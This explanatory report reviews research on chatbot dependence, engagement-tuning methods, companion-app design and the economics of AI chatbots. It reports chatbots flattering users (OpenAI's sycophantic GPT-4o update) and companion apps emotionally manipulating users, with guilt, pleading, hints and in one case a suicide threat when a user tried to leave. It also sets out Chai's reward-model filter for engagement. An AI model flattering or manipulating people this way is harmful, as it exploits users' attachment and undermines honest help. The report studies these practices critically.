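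Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. That 23% includes people who talked to cold versions of the chatbot. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or roughly 25% of people with warm versions against 21% with cold ones. So most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one. Each person also gave only four weekly answers about sadness, so some people will land in this group by chance. The effect was larger for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, the combination closest to a companion app, with one extra person for every 11.

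The trial could not show whether anyone used a chatbot more than they had planned. Sessions had a fixed length and participants earned £12 an hour, so their attendance was not evidence of weak self-control.

A month of conversations also did little for people's well-being. The warm versions improved mood slightly more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage faded, and after four weeks there was no clear difference between the two groups in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed their emotions ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in another trial who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations seem to have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is only suggestive, because people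 were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people choose chatbots?

Surveys can include people who have talked to the same character for two years, which a four-week trial cannot do. But those people chose their chatbot, and a lonely person has more reason than most to download a companion app. If users are lonelier than other people, the app may have made them lonely, or it may have attracted people who already were. Researchers call the second possibility selection, and it affects every survey of chatbot users.

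Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that involved companionship.

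People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being on average (coefficient 0.27). At a given intensity, people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (−0.48), and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. When the researchers judged companionship from the chat histories instead, it was still linked to lower well-being, but intensity was no longer linked to higher well-being.

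There were clear signs of selection. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and they tended to have much lower well-being whatever they used the app for. In a model that controls for the number of close ties, the companionship coefficient is only −0.22 and barely statistically significant. That model also leaves out intensity, so the number of close ties doesn't explain the whole difference between the two estimates. The survey found no sign that using the app for companionship made up for a lack of friends.

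In announcing the paper, Stanford University (2026) said that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show this. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company and to use it intensively.

Following people over time helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively the first time tended to do so the second time, and they also used them more for companionship. This could reflect a habit that reinforces itself, or a lasting taste for chatbots, like that of people who read novels year after year.

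People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. This indirect link between early use and later well-being was small, with effects of about −0.02 to −0.03, and early use did not directly predict later well-being. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether the chatbot displaced friends or whether people turned to the chatbot after losing touch with them.

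The follow-up also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the study provides the least evidence about the people most likely to be dependent. Among those who returned, 108 of 439 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots. Many people can evidently stop, though the survey doesn't show how hard they found it.

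In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used quasi-experiments on social media data to try to get closer to cause and effect. Quasi-experiments look for fair comparisons where nobody has assigned people to groups at random. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also reports that the effects depend heavily on context.

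### What users say about trying to stop

Forum posts are weaker evidence about cause than trials or surveys, but they contain something that trials and surveys mostly miss: people trying to stop and failing. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, the full version of the study that UBC publicised, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They could sort 224 of these into three types:

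| Type | What draws people in | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Endless stories with invented characters | 125 |
| Pseudosocial companion | A bond with a chatbot as a friend or lover | 86 |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | One question after another, without end | 13 |

The roleplayers' problem is often the story itself. One wrote of spending whole days on prompts and characters instead of doing schoolwork. Some had a history of maladaptive daydreaming (fantasies so absorbing that they interfere with daily life) and found that a chatbot made the daydreams more vivid. Someone like this may be dependent without being attached to any one character, and a questionnaire about emotional bonds could easily miss them.

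Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described a chatbot that dominated the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with the rest of the person's life, and 19% described distress when the person stopped using it. Relapse, or being unable to cut down, is the symptom closest to this report's definition of dependence, and it appeared in 45 entries (23%). None of those 45 belonged to the question-and-answer type, but only nine entries of that type mentioned any symptoms.

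Like other forum posts, these entries can't show how common the problem is, but they counter the objection that nobody had shown any impaired control. The quality of the product does little to explain why a person would delete an app, reinstall it, and count the days since the last chat.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) worked on a far larger scale, with 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, though a language model found only 8,207 descriptions of exchanges between a person and a companion chatbot in them. The model then identified the chatbot's role, how it had helped or harmed the person, and any signs of addiction. Mood changes were the most common sign for every role, and appeared in 38% of exchanges with chatbots acting as romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was most common with chatbots acting as coaches, at 25%.

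The study's weakness is what it counts as a sign of addiction. One user sent a picture of a burrito to an AI boyfriend and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The study uses this as an example of two signs of addiction, but it would also describe an ordinary crush. The result for coaches may have a similar weakness. People who want coaching often already have trouble at work or at home, and a language model reading their posts could wrongly attribute that trouble to the chatbot. The study is more useful as a catalogue of how companions help and harm people than as a measure of addiction.

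### Evidence that chatbots help

Much of the same research also reports benefits. Agarwal and colleagues found slightly more benefits than harms in the posts they analyzed (11,245 against 10,852), and emotional support was the most widespread benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the largest group of participants, 45%, came to both like the chatbot more and want it more, as people do with most things they enjoy. Zhang and colleagues cite five earlier studies, including one by De Freitas and colleagues, in which companions made people less lonely, supported them emotionally or helped them feel heard.

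These findings deserve the same scrutiny as the findings of harm. Selection can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is, since people who get nothing from one tend to leave and so drop out of later surveys of its users. Relief over a day or a week may also fade, as the lift in mood did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the fact that some users become dependent is not a reason to dismiss the benefits. A widow who feels less alone at two in the morning is better off at that moment, even if she loses sleep. It is harder to know whether she would choose the same hours of conversation if she could decide ahead of time, at lunchtime.

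The trials offer a little indirect evidence of habit, one half of the economists' test, since some kinds of conversation raised people's stated wish to talk to an AI again. None of the studies above measured the other half, whether people will pay to have their future chatbot use limited. Forum users who delete their accounts are restricting themselves at no charge, which suggests that some people would want such limits. Self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31% of social media use, but a similar estimate for chatbots would require an experiment that offers users the choice to pay for limits.

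### How common is dependence, and where?

No figure in this research is a sound estimate of how many people are dependent on chatbots. The figures that most resemble one are Kirk and colleagues' 23%, which measures something milder than dependence, and the percentages from Reddit, which don't describe the general population.

Surveys at least show how many people use AI for emotional support. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, chosen to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity, 33% had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Shi and colleagues cite an American survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such conversations made up roughly 3% of the total on ChatGPT and Claude. Most people who use chatbots this way do so too rarely to be dependent on them for comfort.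 Many of the daily users are presumably content with their use, though some people outside this group will be dependent on roleplay or on asking chatbots questions.

From the evidence, I think dependence is real but uncommon among chatbot users as a whole, and much more common among people who use chatbots for company or roleplay. The low scores in the ChatGPT trial suggest that it is uncommon overall, although most participants were light users. Participants who had used companion apps before scored higher on both emotional dependence and problematic use. People with few close ties are more likely to seek a chatbot's company, which probably puts them at greater risk, but nobody has shown that loneliness itself leads to dependence. The largest gap in the research is on teenagers. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI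 companion, but their own surveys and Kirk and colleagues' trials included only adults.

The risk per user is probably highest on companion apps. Roleplay and companionship account for 211 of the 224 entries that Shen and colleagues could classify, even though general assistants have far more users. Some of that imbalance arises because several of the chosen forums exist to discuss companions, and some because people can roleplay with ChatGPT too. People who can't stop asking a chatbot questions may also be slower to see it as a problem, because it feels like learning.

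Most dependent people may use general-purpose chatbots even if companion apps carry a higher risk per user. ChatGPT has about 60 times as many weekly users as Character.AI has monthly users. If one in 20 Character.AI users were dependent, ChatGPT would have as many dependent users at a rate of one in 1,200. A trial of 981 people is far too small to detect that rate.

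## How can a chatbot be tuned to hold its users, and has this been done?

Kirk and colleagues made one model warmer or colder and showed that a chatbot's manner can change how much people want it. Companies can go further because they can watch millions of real conversations and keep whatever brings people back. They can train a model on how long people talk or on what people approve of, or add features such as notifications and rewards. A study can show that a method works without showing that a company used it to hold people, and some widely quoted findings show neither.

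### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

The most openly documented case is Chai, a companion app. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how its maker, Chai Research, set out to make its chatbot more engaging. They began with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Then they added a filter:

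1. They took past conversations from the app and marked each of the chatbot's replies as a success if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and as a failure otherwise.
2. They trained a second, smaller language model, called a reward model, to predict success from the reply and the conversation so far.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed only the one that the reward model scored highest.

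In symbols, the user sees whichever of the four drafts r has the highest value of

P(user continues | r, conversation so far)

If users answer teasers more often than plain replies, the filter will select teasers without anyone having to decide what makes a reply engaging or write a manipulative line.

The researchers also built a second filter that predicted whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and a third that combined both predictions. They compared the three in an A/B test, in which separate groups of users get different versions of a product. The table shows the changes over 30 days, relative to new users who had no filter.

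| What the filter predicts | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 new users would normally have been active on day 30, the combined filter would have raised that number to about 130.

The filter designed only to lengthen conversations lengthened them the most but raised retention the least. The filter that removed replies people disliked barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined filter's lead over the one that removed disliked replies could be due to chance. A company that wants customers to return the next month may do better by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging conversations.

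The researchers stayed with four drafts, although choosing from 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. Each doubling of the number of drafts doubles the computing cost of a conversation, and an extra second's delay in replying shortened conversations by 3%.

Chai's experiment shows that the method worked and that the company meant to increase engagement, but not that it intended to make people dependent. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and come back because they are enjoying themselves, which conversation length and return visits can't establish. GPT-J was also far weaker than today's chatbots, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the same filter would add now. Microsoft had explicitly optimised Xiaoice for engagement before Chai's experiment, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025).

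### How approval turned into flattery

A company can also unintentionally build a chatbot that flatters people. Developers commonly tune a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model drafts replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If one signal is users' approval, and users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

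ChatGPT became more sycophantic in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then its default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

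Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring an older version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

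Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail about that A/B test in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of the update on users, and staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate people, but OpenAI released it.

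The two accounts are consistent, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares in such tests. Neither suggests that anyone there wanted the chatbot to flatter users, but the company gave more weight to figures showing that people came back than to a warning about the chatbot's manner. The episode doesn't show that HH made anyone dependent, because the versions also differed in skills such as science and coding, and better answers may explain some of the extra visits.

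HH was popular in the test, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it once it was released. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. People may enjoy flattery until they notice it, though those who complained may not have been typical. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which had gains in maths, science and coding that it didn't want to lose. This only partly fixed the problem, because the March version was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

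### Are newer models more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, each from a user already leaning one way on a decision. The models tended to favour the user's side, but newer ones did so no more than older ones. If users reliably rewarded flattery, one would expect chatbots to become more sycophantic over time.

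Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want more flattery than they get. They had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. When participants used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, they found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Even with the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they did without a chatbot.

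Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already give people about as much validation as they want. That fits the complaints about HH better than it fits the earlier A/B test. But their participants made one-off decisions, and their comparison between models covers only the first reply. Someone who has just quarrelled with her boyfriend may want more agreement than someone choosing investments. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed a woman who turned to her AI companion more and more because she could count on it to take her side.

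### Memory, notifications and daily rewards

Chen and Hiniker's study covers 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used companion apps, while others had formed the relationship with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The study shows what the features are like for the people who use them, but it can't show how common any behaviour is, because the sample is small and everyone in it was chosen for having had such a relationship.

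Memory made several participants feel that the chatbot cared. One was touched when hers brought up a small detail she had mentioned much earlier. Memory also makes a chatbot more useful, so a company has good reasons to add it besides holding users. Follow-up questions are useful too, but participants described chatbots that ended every turn with one. After one man had said he was feeling low and then felt better, the conversation could have ended naturally, but the chatbot asked him to describe the feeling further.

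Unprompted messages are harder to defend as help. While one participant was visiting her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025 (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) and found that all five prompted people to come back regularly, for example with notifications or expressions of worry after an absence. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for switching notifications on.

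Several apps also borrowed techniques from video games. Replika, Linky and Paradot rewarded the first visit of each day and tracked the "relationship" in levels that unlocked new features. Linky had slot-machine games. Paradot displayed a message that a character was forming memories of the user, then prompted the researcher to subscribe when they tried to look at them.

Rauh and colleagues counted 276 "dark patterns" in the five apps, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They counted these designs regardless of the designer's intent, so some may not have been deliberate. The total also includes confusing prices and oversized "subscribe" buttons, which may cost people money without keeping them on the app. The researchers did not measure whether any feature made people use an app more.

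Some features nevertheless show what a company wants. A daily reward exists only because somebody chose to build it, so it is good evidence that the company wants people to visit every day. A pleading message is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce one that nobody at the company planned.

### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

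To test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. They found none for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers only the other five apps.

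The researchers then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. They got either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows these results beside the audit of real apps.

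| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
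| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than a plain farewell. The most effective was a hint: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The headline claim that manipulation raises activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times comes from this tactic.

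That multiple is so large because people who got a plain farewell did almost nothing afterwards. The hint kept people for 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a plain farewell. Unlike "take care", the hint also invites a reply, since people had to write back to learn what the one more thing was. They stayed out of curiosity, and people replied to some of the other tactics out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. Among the people who kept writing and whose chats the researchers read, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

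In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. These results are solid, but they cover a single goodbye and an effect of a minute and a half, which is far from dependence. They don't show whether anyone would come back the next day or find it harder to quit.

People who read a reply that used one of the cruder tactics, in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm or begged the user not to leave, were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. They were also more likely to say the company deserved to be sued. The hint produced no measurable backlash, although readers found it more manipulative than a plain farewell. If people behave as they said they would, fear of losing customers might discourage a company from using the crudest tactics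 but not the hint, which was the most effective.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a chatbot's pleas draw on people's urge to look after someone in distress. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon a companion in need. Guilt explained none of the extra activity in the experiment, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that such pleas work better on more attached users, but this still needs testing.

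Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest he may be right. One woman, who had decided to delete Replika after an exam, said its farewell made her second-guess everything. Another told a Character.AI character that she wanted to break up, and it replied by threatening suicide. This frightened her, though she knew it wasn't a real person.

A chatbot may beg without its company having programmed it to. Another user had created the character that made the threat and had based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. In the audit, the chatbots on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI were also playing popular characters, some of which may be clingy by design. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from training for engagement, from developers' instructions or from neither. Chai, the only app in the audit whose maker had published a method of training for engagement,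 had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it at all. The audit found no manipulation by Flourish, which suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to. A company that has read the audit and leaves them in place does so knowingly.

### The companies' own safeguards

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. Keeping the second promise would prevent a repeat of the decision to release HH, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI does so.

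In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises better, but that it still faltered when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

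ChatGPT also now encourages people to take a break during long sessions, as some laws require of companion chatbots used by minors. A reminder is much weaker than the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, so the success of those limits is weak evidence of what a reminder would do.

OpenAI has also published a measure of emotional reliance. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. The figure measures attachment, not dependence, and because it rests on the company's own reading of conversations, it could miss people who want to stop and can't, since they might never mention it to the chatbot.

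Some users found the safer model, GPT-5, cold, and their protests over losing GPT-4o were a sign of how attached they had become. By October 2025 OpenAI was letting people choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The memo he linked to set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

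## Does it matter whether a chatbot is paid for by advertising, subscription or use?

A video site can show the same clip to a million people at little cost, but a chatbot has to compute each reply anew. In 2025, OpenAI aimed to gain 5% more daily users, which would also increase its computing bill. Whether more use raises profits depends on how people pay.

### What one more hour is worth

Let r be the revenue a company gets from one more hour of conversation, and c the compute cost of that hour. Leaving aside any effect on whether the user stays, the company gains from the extra hour only if

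r > c

How people pay changes r far more than c. All the numbers in the table are invented, and c is 5 cents an hour throughout.

| How the company earns money | r | r − c |
|---|---|---|
| Six ads an hour at 1.5 cents each | 9 cents | +4 cents |
| Six ads an hour at half a cent each | 3 cents | −2 cents |
| Flat subscription of $10 a month | 0 | −5 cents |
| Usage fee of 20 cents an hour | 20 cents | +15 cents |
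| In-app purchases, with $5 spent every 20 hours | 25 cents | +20 cents |

Advertising makes r positive, but not necessarily greater than c. A mattress company will also pay more to reach someone who is asking about mattresses than someone who is talking about her divorce. Long emotional conversations may therefore lose money for a company funded by advertising, unless they lead users to return to the same app when they want to buy something.

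Under the flat subscription in the table, someone who talks for 20 hours a month costs the company $1 in computing and leaves it $9, while someone who talks for 200 hours leaves it nothing. If nothing else affected profit, the company would earn the most from subscribers who paid but didn't use the chatbot, as a gym does from members who rarely come.

But people who get nothing out of an app tend to cancel, so a company can profit from increasing use even when each extra hour costs it money. Suppose 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscription then lasts ten months and is worth 10 × $9 = $90. Now suppose a new feature, such as a daily message from the character, adds 20 hours of use a month and cuts cancellations to 8%. At 5 cents an hour, the extra use reduces what the company keeps from $9 a month to $8, but the average subscription now lasts 12.5 months and is worth $100.

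It would do better still with a feature that cut cancellations to 8% without adding any hours, which would bring in $112.50. So under a flat fee, a company gains more from users' attachment than from long conversations. A widower who says good night to his Replika character, chats for twenty minutes and would never consider cancelling is close to the ideal subscriber, and a better one than a student who is still chatting at two in the morning.

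Chai's experiment suggests that a company can pursue retention separately from conversation length. The filter that removed disliked replies raised retention far more than conversation length, so it would suit a company that charges a flat fee much better than the filter trained to keep people talking. This is fairly good for users, who get better replies. But a character that pleads with people not to cancel might also raise retention, and a flat fee gives the company no reason to prefer one method to the other.

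Most chatbots also have a free version, and an extra hour of free use can pay for itself by turning a user into a subscriber. If the hour raises the chance that someone subscribes by one in a thousand, and a subscription is worth $90, the hour is worth 9 cents to the company. Companies can also limit how many messages each plan includes and sell a more expensive plan to people who run out. Heavy users who keep hitting the limit and upgrade are then paying more for more use, even though each plan has a flat price.

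Usage fees and in-app purchases give companies the strongest reason to want more use. Usage fees have a safeguard, because the customer sees the bill, and many customers are businesses with someone whose job is to reduce it. In-app purchases on companion apps lack that safeguard, because the person paying is the one attached to the character, and an in-app currency such as Linky's makes it harder to see what anything costs.

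The company that makes the app and the company that makes the model can also have opposite incentives. A companion app company may charge users a flat fee but pay its language model supplier by the amount of text. A long conversation then costs the app company money and earns the supplier more.

### How the companies earn money now

OpenAI uses all of these except the kind of in-app purchases that companion apps sell. It started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Advertisers could reach one market in April and 63 countries by 24 September, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. By 21 October they could reach 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

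Advertising revenue has grown about as fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the figure was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. These annualised figures assume that recent sales will continue for a whole year, and the $3 billion figure reflects one of the strongest weeks of the year for advertising.

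Even at $3 billion a year, advertising brings in only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure must be higher for people who see ads, because subscribers can avoid them and some countries don't have them. But advertising probably still earns little from most hours of conversation.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched ads, people could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan. A free user without ads brings in no direct revenue and costs c for every hour of use, so it makes sense to ration that person. OpenAI was willing to supply more messages to free users who saw ads. This links advertising directly to how much conversation a company wants to provide, although the link takes the form of a higher limit rather than pressure to use it.

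In its pitch to advertisers, OpenAI stresses the decisions people make with ChatGPT, such as choosing business software or planning a renovation. This is mildly reassuring, because companies that sell social media advertising like to talk about time spent instead. A user who chooses a kitchen supplier in ten minutes may be worth more to advertisers than one who roleplays all evening.

Meta earns from conversations less directly. As Ji and colleagues note, it uses what people say to its AI features to personalise the ads they see across its apps, so r comes from a better-chosen ad on Instagram later that day. The first conversation in which a woman mentions her pregnancy could be valuable to Meta, while the fiftieth probably adds little. An hour with the chatbot may replace an hour on Instagram, where she would have seen ads, and r could then be negative. On the other hand, people who talk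 to a character on Meta's apps are not talking to one on a rival's.

Google places ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and chooses them using both the question and the generated answer. Microsoft has designed ad formats for its assistant, Copilot. Both are closer to search advertising than to companionship, and the companies would benefit more from additional shopping searches than from longer conversations.

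*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has kept its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. Anthropic sells subscriptions and charges businesses for use. Refusing advertising removes one reason to prolong people's conversations, but the company still loses revenue when a subscriber cancels.

Companion apps rely more on subscriptions and in-app purchases. Replika mainly sells subscriptions, and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, launched its companion characters in 2025 as a feature for paying subscribers. People are willing to pay for such products. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier. Character.ai, the best-known companion app, nevertheless went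 bankrupt that October.

### Character.AI, where engagement did not pay

Character.AI users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), the investment firm a16z's announcement that it was backing the company. Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive, gave a figure of 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. An investor and a chief executive both have reason to choose a flattering average, but nobody seems to dispute that users spent a very long time talking to the chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company put its audience at more than 20 million people a month.

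The finances became public after the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Colin Adams, its chief executive by then, described them in a court declaration that Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported for the news site 404 Media. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the main figures:

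| | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Compute in 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute in 2025 | $10 million |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Revenue in the company's best month was about half its average monthly spending on computing in 2025. It would not have covered computing in 2026 either, even after the company moved to cheaper hardware and stopped developing its own models from scratch.

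But very few users paid. At $9.99 a month, $2.8 million is about 280,000 subscriptions, or one for every 70 monthly users. For the other 69, r was zero until the company introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025. Before that, each hour they spent with a character cost the company money, and the only return was the chance that they would subscribe one day.

Character.AI's computing cost roughly 1.25 cents per hour of conversation, if all 20 million monthly users talked for 80 minutes a day (800 million hours a month) and the computing bill was $10 million a month. The true figure is probably higher, since the 80-minute average more likely covers only the days people open the app. It could also be lower, because some of the computing went into developing models. On the same assumption about usage, revenue in the best month was about two-thirds of a cent an hour, so Character.AI may have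 gone under because it was short by a cent or so an hour.

To close the gap, the company added in-app purchases alongside advertising in early 2026, so that more of its revenue would rise with use. It also cut the cost of each reply. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes an app full of ads in which models that people liked had been replaced by a set called Pipsqueak 2 that felt lower in quality. One user found the new model generic and said it narrated what a character did without joining in the dialogue. These changes can't have made the app harder to stop using.

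It is debatable how much of the failure was due to lawsuits. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers. But computing and salaries alone came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even with no legal bills and with revenue at its peak every month, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month.

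The bankruptcy of one company that charged so few of its users can't establish that the economics of AI don't work, though Koebler takes it as a sign that they don't. The research firm Sacra reports in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* that Replika has a much smaller audience but earns more from each user because it relies more on subscriptions. How a companion app charges seems to matter at least as much as how long people talk to it.

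The case shows that holding people's attention is not enough to make money. It is less reassuring about what companies will try, because investors did pay for those two hours a day. They put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and a16z's announcement presented the hours as evidence of success. As long as investors treat engagement as a sign of future profit, a company can afford to pursue it at a loss. In terms of the condition, investors temporarily supply r.

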